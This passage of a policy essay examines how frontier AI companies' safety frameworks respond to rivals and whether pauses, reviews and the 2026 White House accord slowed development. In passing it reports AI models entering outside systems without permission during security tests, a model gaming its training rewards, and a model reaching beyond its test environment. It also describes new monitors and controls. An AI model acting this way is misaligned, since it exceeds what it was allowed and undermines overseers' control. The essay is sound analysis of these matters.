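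If algorithms are the main reason for Anthropic's lead, its rivals can copy much of what it has found. That would fit the short leads in Epoch AI's data. It would also make the ability to keep finding new methods more valuable than any single discovery.

Headcount is no guide to talent. Anthropic came first with roughly half the staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. xAI's model tied with one of OpenAI's best in September, after half of xAI's founders had left. A few dozen exceptional researchers might matter more than thousands of other staff, but there is no good public way to identify them or measure how much each contributes.

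Money explains the gap between American and Chinese companies better than it explains the ranking among the American ones. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Less revenue means fewer chips and experiments, and limits on chip exports make the shortage worse. But Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising, and neither was in the lead. Money can also be a result of leading as well as a cause, because the best model attracts customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next one.

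Worry about risk may be part of some of these explanations rather than an alternative to them. Amodei's strategy relies on a reputation for care helping Anthropic recruit and sell. If researchers joined because they feared what a less careful company would do, then the company's own fears helped put it ahead by attracting talent. Comparing salaries, computing power and model scores can't separate the effects of worry and talent. It would help to know how many of Anthropic's best researchers turned down more money elsewhere, and whether they did so because they were worried about risk.

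## Do less careful rivals loosen the others' rules?

A developer that trails the frontier could still set the industry's standard of care if the companies ahead of it relaxed their own rules to match. Evidence of this would be in safety frameworks, the written rules that state which safeguards each company requires at each level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve of these frameworks.

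A framework that lets a company loosen safeguards when rivals are careless is weaker evidence than a company actually loosening a rule and citing its rivals. Even a case like that would not be enough to support the unilateralist's curse, because ordinary competition could also cause it. The evidence would have to show that a company loosened a rule because of the developer least worried about catastrophic risk.

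### What the rules permit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A "Critical" model could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

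OpenAI's framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI put this more bluntly in the post introducing the framework: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

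The conditions are stricter than the line suggests, but staying more protective than a rival with no safeguards requires very little. The test of overall risk can also fail when several developers apply it one after another. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 4% yearly chance of a serious biological attack, and each further poorly guarded model adds half a percentage point. Four more developers could each weaken their safeguards and truthfully report a small increase, but together they would raise the yearly chance to 6%.

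OpenAI can also take rivals into account without having to announce it. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what rivals have already released and how well they protect it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets rivals' conduct affect ordinary decisions too. If a model could help people cause severe harm, Google DeepMind may consider what similar public models can do and how well their makers guard them. For example, it reasons that if rivals have equally capable models with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, if others protect comparable models no better. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the rival.

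An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework warned that whether the company adopted the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The current introduction omits that warning, but the framework still says that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall because it adds lower warning levels and a higher security standard. It also objects that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, which matters a great deal for a rule about what counts as a comparable rival.

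Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, has no such clause among its risk thresholds, but rivals can still affect a model's rating. One way a model can be rated critical is if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk. A model that only matches what a rival's model already offers doesn't uniquely enable anything, so a rival's careless release could keep Meta's next model from being rated critical on those grounds. The model could still be rated high, and Meta would then have to reduce the risk before release.

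| Company | What can depend on rivals | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires in one area of capability | Public notice; no meaningful rise in overall risk; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Whether safeguards against misuse, and security for weights, are adequate | Its own judgement; security must at least match comparable models |
| Anthropic | Whether it must delay its most capable models; whether it can justify a risk | Published reasoning; approval by its board and trustees if rivals are a major reason |
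| Meta | Whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack | The model can still rate as high |

xAI has a framework too, but its wording probably matters less than the others', given that the Future of Life Institute's graders found nothing tying its test results to its releases.

Rivals' progress does not change what most of these companies count as dangerous. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be bioweapon maker with the help available from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could seem harmless because it was only slightly better than the last. The companies have left themselves more freedom in how they respond once a model counts as dangerous.

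### Has OpenAI used its clause?

OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause and has not announced one, which is good evidence that it has not invoked the clause. It could still have given weight to rivals through the quieter route without telling anyone.

OpenAI's best-known recent changes made its rules stricter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which OpenAI published after the Hugging Face break-in, describes tighter isolation for training runs and a new system that watches models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also slowed some training, and it did not mention rivals' safeguards as a reason for doing more or less.

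In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But the update was not ready on August 7, 2026, when the company determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the August determination.

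OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, and its rules for accepting a risk do not mention rivals' safeguards. OpenAI may therefore find that citing competitors, which its own policy allows, is less useful with a regulator. The rewritten Preparedness Framework will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions, because the company can keep, tighten or drop the clause on competitors after an incident that its own models caused.

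### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the protections Anthropic would need at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic was committed to those protections whether or not other companies had them.

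The first version of the promise, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception, saying it might lower its requirements if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic, whose leader was the most worried, thus had a general clause about rivals six months before OpenAI did.

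Anthropic loosened other rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) explains that in 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it released the first model under its next security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing a model, from the threats that standard had to cover. It reasoned that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around safeguards.

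On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended the general promise to pause. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented it as reinforcing what had worked and making the company more accountable. Anthropic gives a more direct reason in the policy itself, arguing that pausing alone could hand the lead to careless rivals. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

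The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The clearest gap concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a novel biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that every developer protect such a model's weights at roughly level four on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. On its own, it promises only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on the worst threats.

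For its most capable models, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its own is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs.

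Neither promise applies when one careless competitor is close behind. The second requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single exception releases Anthropic from it. The first also seems unlikely to apply soon, because OpenAI's best model was only three points behind Anthropic's in November. Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic can still choose to pause, but the policy doesn't require it to in these cases. This comes close to building the unilateralist's curse into a company's rules, except that the outcome depends on the least careful developer rather than the least worried one.

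Even these promises apply only at a high level of capability. Either a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI must have plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In the policy's example, if the effective resources behind a model normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean they grew 81-fold. In July Anthropic added that it would not count cases where AI research tools speed up progress but other obstacles keep the overall rate constant.

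Anthropic added some checks. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on rivals to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and protections compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If rivals play a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. Google DeepMind's framework has no similar requirements for when it takes rivals into account.

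Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers still regard the change as a broken commitment. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had cut back its commitments because of competition, which he thinks is oversimplified but "doesn’t seem wrong". He also asks why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic reverse the changes and describes frameworks across the industry as having "weak teeth".

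Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is sound if its rivals would take the lead. But a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had arisen. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below a threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have brought further obligations. The timing suggests both that rivals were getting closer and that the old rules were about to require more of Anthropic, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic acted to avoid those obligations.

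Anthropic clearly loosened a rule here and gave its competitors as the reason, but it named no competitor and pointed to no particular release. It was worried about the developers with "the weakest protections", who are not necessarily the least worried about catastrophe. Musk worries about catastrophe, for example, yet xAI received a failing safety grade under him.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google had powerful chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept them from the general public. In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. The newspaper also described a "green lane" for faster ethical review of products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the following month.

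Evidently, a rival's release quickly made Google less cautious. But that rival was OpenAI, whose chief executive had been warning about superhuman AI since before the company existed. The main risks listed in Google's presentation were copyright, privacy and antitrust, so the company was mostly reconsidering legal and commercial dangers. It also had no safety framework to loosen, because Google DeepMind didn't publish its first until May 2024. The episode is good evidence that competition weakens caution, but it provides almost no evidence that the least worried developer is responsible.

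### Open weights

Published model weights put more lasting pressure on closed developers than a rival's chatbot does, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Open models trail closed ones by six or seven months, so if a closed developer withholds a hacking ability, attackers may have to wait only that long to get it. The delay can still help if defenders use it to repair their systems, but the developer has less reason to keep restrictions in place for years.

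The best evidence that open models changed a closed developer's behaviour comes from OpenAI. It had published no weights for a new language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That August OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss. Altman told CNBC that one factor was the prospect of a world built mostly on Chinese open models.

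OpenAI took rivals into account in the safety assessment too. Before publishing the larger model, the company's staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since outsiders could do the same. They concluded that this version did not reach the High level. They also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing ones, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, scored nearly as well on most tests.

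The second answer, the comparison with rivals, is the kind of reasoning that worries critics of the framework. OpenAI did not need it here, because the framework requires no special safeguards for a model below High. If a later open model reached High, OpenAI might have to rely on that comparison, and its decision would show much more about whether rivals can weaken its rules.

OpenAI has since used the spread of AI as an argument for sharing its hacking tools more widely with defenders. In a cybersecurity plan, it predicts that such abilities won't stay "concentrated within a small number of leading American labs for long", and proposes wider access for "trusted actors". Someone still has to decide whom to trust under this plan, whereas people who use published weights need no one's approval.

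Meta's influence is harder to find. Its Llama models had made it the best-known American publisher of weights, but *Life After Llama* describes how it turned away from that strategy with Muse Spark. The least worried large American developer had adopted its rivals' practice of withholding weights for its best model. Google DeepMind allows itself to publish the weights of a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it names no rival in that provision.

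In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a public letter in support of open weights. Such a letter can influence what governments allow developers to publish, but Meta still kept its own strongest model closed. The new safeguards OpenAI described that August were stricter than before, and its account did not mention open weights.

The Chinese releases affected what OpenAI published, but we can't tell from them whether the least worried developer caused this, because the Chinese leaders' estimates of the risk are mostly unknown. Altman was also describing a contest over whose technology the world would use, and he could have had the same concern even if DeepSeek's founder were more worried about catastrophic risk than anyone else in the industry.

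### Looking for the least worried rival

The closest thing to direct influence from Meta is in OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, and it acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly inspired them. Both companies require, for example, that a harm be possible only with the help of advanced AI, and that it be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

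OpenAI then used its criteria to drop persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the list of dangers it tracks. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. Fortune reported that tests for whether a model could spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. The least worried American developer had therefore helped to shape a rule under which OpenAI tracks fewer dangers.

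But OpenAI adopted an idea from the framework of Meta, its least worried rival, without saying that Meta's carelessness had made OpenAI's caution pointless. It might have dropped persuasion anyway, since it argued that much of the problem needs society-wide solutions. In the same revision, OpenAI also borrowed from Anthropic, its most worried rival, by introducing reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, which it said paralleled Anthropic's policy.

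## Can more worried developers slow the others?

Under the unilateralist's curse, a developer that holds back achieves little, because another soon takes the step it avoided. Anthropic tested this in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic (2026) named eleven of these partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, so one of its closest competitors had access to the model. Meta and xAI were not among the eleven.

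By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and about 150 more organisations were joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 9, nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview but had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, a version without the cyber safeguards, still went only to approved partners.

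In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) expected similar abilities to appear elsewhere before long. OpenAI had comparable abilities by July at the latest, when it disclosed that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, about 15 weeks after Anthropic announced the restriction. The real gap may have been much shorter, since a model can have an ability for some time before anyone sees it used. Open-weight models probably took longer. At the lag Epoch AI estimated for hacking, they would have reached the level of Mythos Preview in October or November.

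By September OpenAI, like Anthropic, was releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI its own reasons to do this, so it may not have been following Anthropic. Meanwhile, Zuckerberg was calling it dangerous for laboratories to hold back strong models.

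The restriction was useful even though a competitor caught up, because it gave defenders a head start. If the partners fix half of their remaining flaws every four weeks, about 21% are left after nine weeks and about 7% after 15 weeks. The partners keep that benefit whatever OpenAI does next. An organisation outside the programme benefits much less, unless it runs software that a partner has repaired. The curse is a poor guide to this kind of restraint, because the developer only needs to be early.

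But Anthropic had already trained the model. Keeping it from the public did not stop the company from using it or training the next one, so the restriction delayed release but did not necessarily slow development.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems without permission during security tests. Each company then stopped part of its work. The table combines the account OpenAI gave on August 18 with the one Anthropic gave on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

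| Company | What stopped | For how long | Last reported state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied | Some running under new controls; many involving Astra still paused |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | No end date given | On hold, with smaller runs going ahead |
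| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | From July 23; briefly for internal tests | Resumed with new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed |

These pauses were narrower than some of the coverage implied. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models, but Anthropic said it had paused training only in higher-risk environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) wrote that OpenAI had paused "some aspects" of training. Neither company reported stopping pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning. Even a complete two-week halt would have had little effect on annual progress, because two weeks is only 4% of a year.

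Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation. It began reviewing its test records on July 23, stopped all hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It might not have looked so soon if OpenAI had kept quiet. But Anthropic was responding to information about a danger, not to an example of restraint. Both companies had also just had an embarrassing failure, which would make almost any developer more careful, whatever its p(doom).

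Anthropic had already slowed some of its own work before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could cheat on. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new product features. OpenAI's record before its incident looks worse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

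On September 2 Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to disclose a training pause. By his count, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had not disclosed one, although any of them could have paused without telling anyone. Meta had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Zuckerberg says Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. If so, customers waited longer for that product than for a Mythos-class model.

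Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Competitors have little reason to match a pause that one company designs, announces and ends by itself, because they can't check what work has stopped and don't know when it will resume.

### Review before release

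The restriction of Mythos Preview had a larger effect in Washington. The Trump administration had taken a laissez-faire approach to AI regulation before "the Mythos scare", as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls it. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.

A May draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the signed version gives it 30. PPC Land cites an AI adviser who attributes the delay in signing to pushback from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI. According to Fortune (2026), Trump said he did not want "to do anything that’s going to get in the way of" America's lead over China.

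The administration also kept the details of the review confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration in September to publish them. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much a review delays a release or whether officials treat all developers alike.

Officials sometimes went further than a voluntary review. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in mid-July that the US government had intervened twice within about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. These interventions are the best evidence from 2026 that a government can slow a release without a new law.

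Demis Hassabis proposed a more permanent system on July 14. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes a standards body funded mostly by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would set benchmark scores above which any model, open or closed, from any country, counts as "Frontier-class". It would test these models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and deception.

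Developers would at first submit models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company could submit a model the day before its launch and still comply, although Fortune (2026) described the period as at least 30 days. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

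Even a full 30-day review would have a limited effect on pace. If a developer that releases a new model every three months had to hold each one for a month, the public would get each model a month later, but four would still arrive every year, and each would be as big an improvement as before. Development slows only if a model fails the review and the developer has to fix it, or if the developer needs the revenue from one model to train the next.

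A review before release would also have come too late for the summer's incidents, which happened while companies were testing their models. Hassabis partly allows for this by saying that the body could become stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the part of his proposal that could change the pace, but he doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who could order one.

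Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. Hassabis hoped to have the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. But in September the leading companies signed up to something different.

### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

Weeks after keeping Meta out of a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote the agreement that the industry did accept. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that he had the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he had been talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and afterwards circulated a draft while Jensen Huang helped gather support.

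Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text is under 400 words long, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways
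- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. These commitments all concern oversight and don't limit training or set a minimum wait before release, although a company could lose time fixing problems that an auditor finds.

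The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", though the accord's text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", whereas Sacks announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

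The head of Meta, the least worried of the large American developers, drafted the accord. This is weak evidence that more worried companies had persuaded him, because he gave up little. He had already promised in August that Meta's independent directors would review its releases, and he had never objected to a company checking its own models. He had also argued that month that each laboratory should be free to choose its own speed, and the accord allows this.

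A voluntary agreement that everyone has to sign tends to be only as strict as the least willing developer will accept. Suppose five developers would accept delays of up to 90, 60, 30, 14 and 0 days before each release. Three would accept 30 days, so a majority vote or a law could produce a delay of that length. An agreement that needs all five signatures cannot include any delay, though it can still include an outside audit if all five are willing to have one.

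xAI probably has to change the most. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in the summer, and the company has now promised to form one and to let an outsider check its work. Anthropic already had internal safety teams and was planning to bring in outside evaluators. For OpenAI, which had worked against state proposals for mandatory audits, a voluntary audit is at least a partial change of position.

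Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. No Chinese developer signed either, so the accord does not cover the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

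| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

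The dates make the accord easier to check, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether xAI or Meta has named an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary and set no date by which an auditor must finish. The White House wrote that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company could miss the date for that meeting without breaking its word. Each company also sets its own standards, and one that thinks the danger is small may set them low.

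### Limits based on measured progress

A limit on the speed of development requires a way to measure that speed. In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published his company's record of pretraining loss and suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), where he published Anthropic's own curve and discussed how well such limits would work.

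Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. It is often converted into perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the two fall together. If laboratories had a shared perplexity limit of 4, none could train a model below it until, for example, its monitors caught an agreed share of harmful actions.

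Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on computing power would be less reliable than a limit on loss, because better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same chips. But Kaplan thinks a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which a complete pacing system would have to make up for.

He notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could stay within its loss limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at hacking or research. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the summer's trouble to reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone might have missed it.

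Anthropic had proposed other measurements in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures come closer to the danger that worries Amodei and Pachocki, but they are harder to compare between companies, which may count a task or a day's work differently.

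In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals restrain themselves only if they can see what the others have built. Companies have good reason to keep that secret, which limited what an outside review of Anthropic could publish. METR had unusually full access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

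That reason is consistent with wanting a slower frontier, since publishing a faster way to do research would speed up everyone. Withholding the details also means competitors must rely on METR's account of what Anthropic is doing. A trusted outsider who sees everything and publishes only conclusions may be the best compromise available, but a competitor that doubts the outsider's judgement will be hard to reassure.

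Pachocki proposes that each laboratory voluntarily adopt limits on loss for itself. This may avoid the antitrust problem that a direct agreement between competitors could raise, but it also means that Meta or a Chinese developer can decline.

### Did the frontier slow?

| Step in 2026 | Does it bind? | What it delays | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction of Mythos Preview | No, Anthropic chose it | General release, by nine weeks | Developers that published similar models without limits |
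| Federal review from June | No, companies volunteer | Release, for up to 30 days | Companies that choose not to take part |
| Summer pauses | No, each company set its own | Some training, for two or more weeks | Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers, as far as anyone disclosed |
| Hassabis's standards body | A proposal, voluntary at first | Release, and development if the body calls a slowdown | Developers of weaker models, by design |
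| White House Accord and its deadlines | "Morally", with no penalties | Nothing directly | Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers |
| Common limits on loss | A proposal, voluntary | Training of stronger models | Anyone who declines |

Frontier AI kept advancing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of publicly available models from November 20, found that the skills needed for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagship models that month. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but any effect they had was too small to show up in the public record.

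Anthropic did more of this than any other developer is known to have done, and its model still ranked first in November. So a company can show this much restraint without losing its place, which should make it easier for others to do the same. But the ranking also means that the restraint cannot have slowed the leader very much.

Some caution did spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both staged their releases, stopped some training and asked METR to examine their incidents, and each now publishes figures it used to keep private. Companies with less worried leaders or weaker safety records agreed, through the White House, to outside audits within months of the first alarm about Mythos, which is faster than the curse would lead one to expect. But oversight was the only restraint that reached Meta and xAI, and only the government delayed any developer against its will.

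Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is a harder test of whether a more worried developer can slow the others. OpenAI was close behind in November, and if it trains at full speed during the delay, it could take the lead and the frontier would hardly slow.
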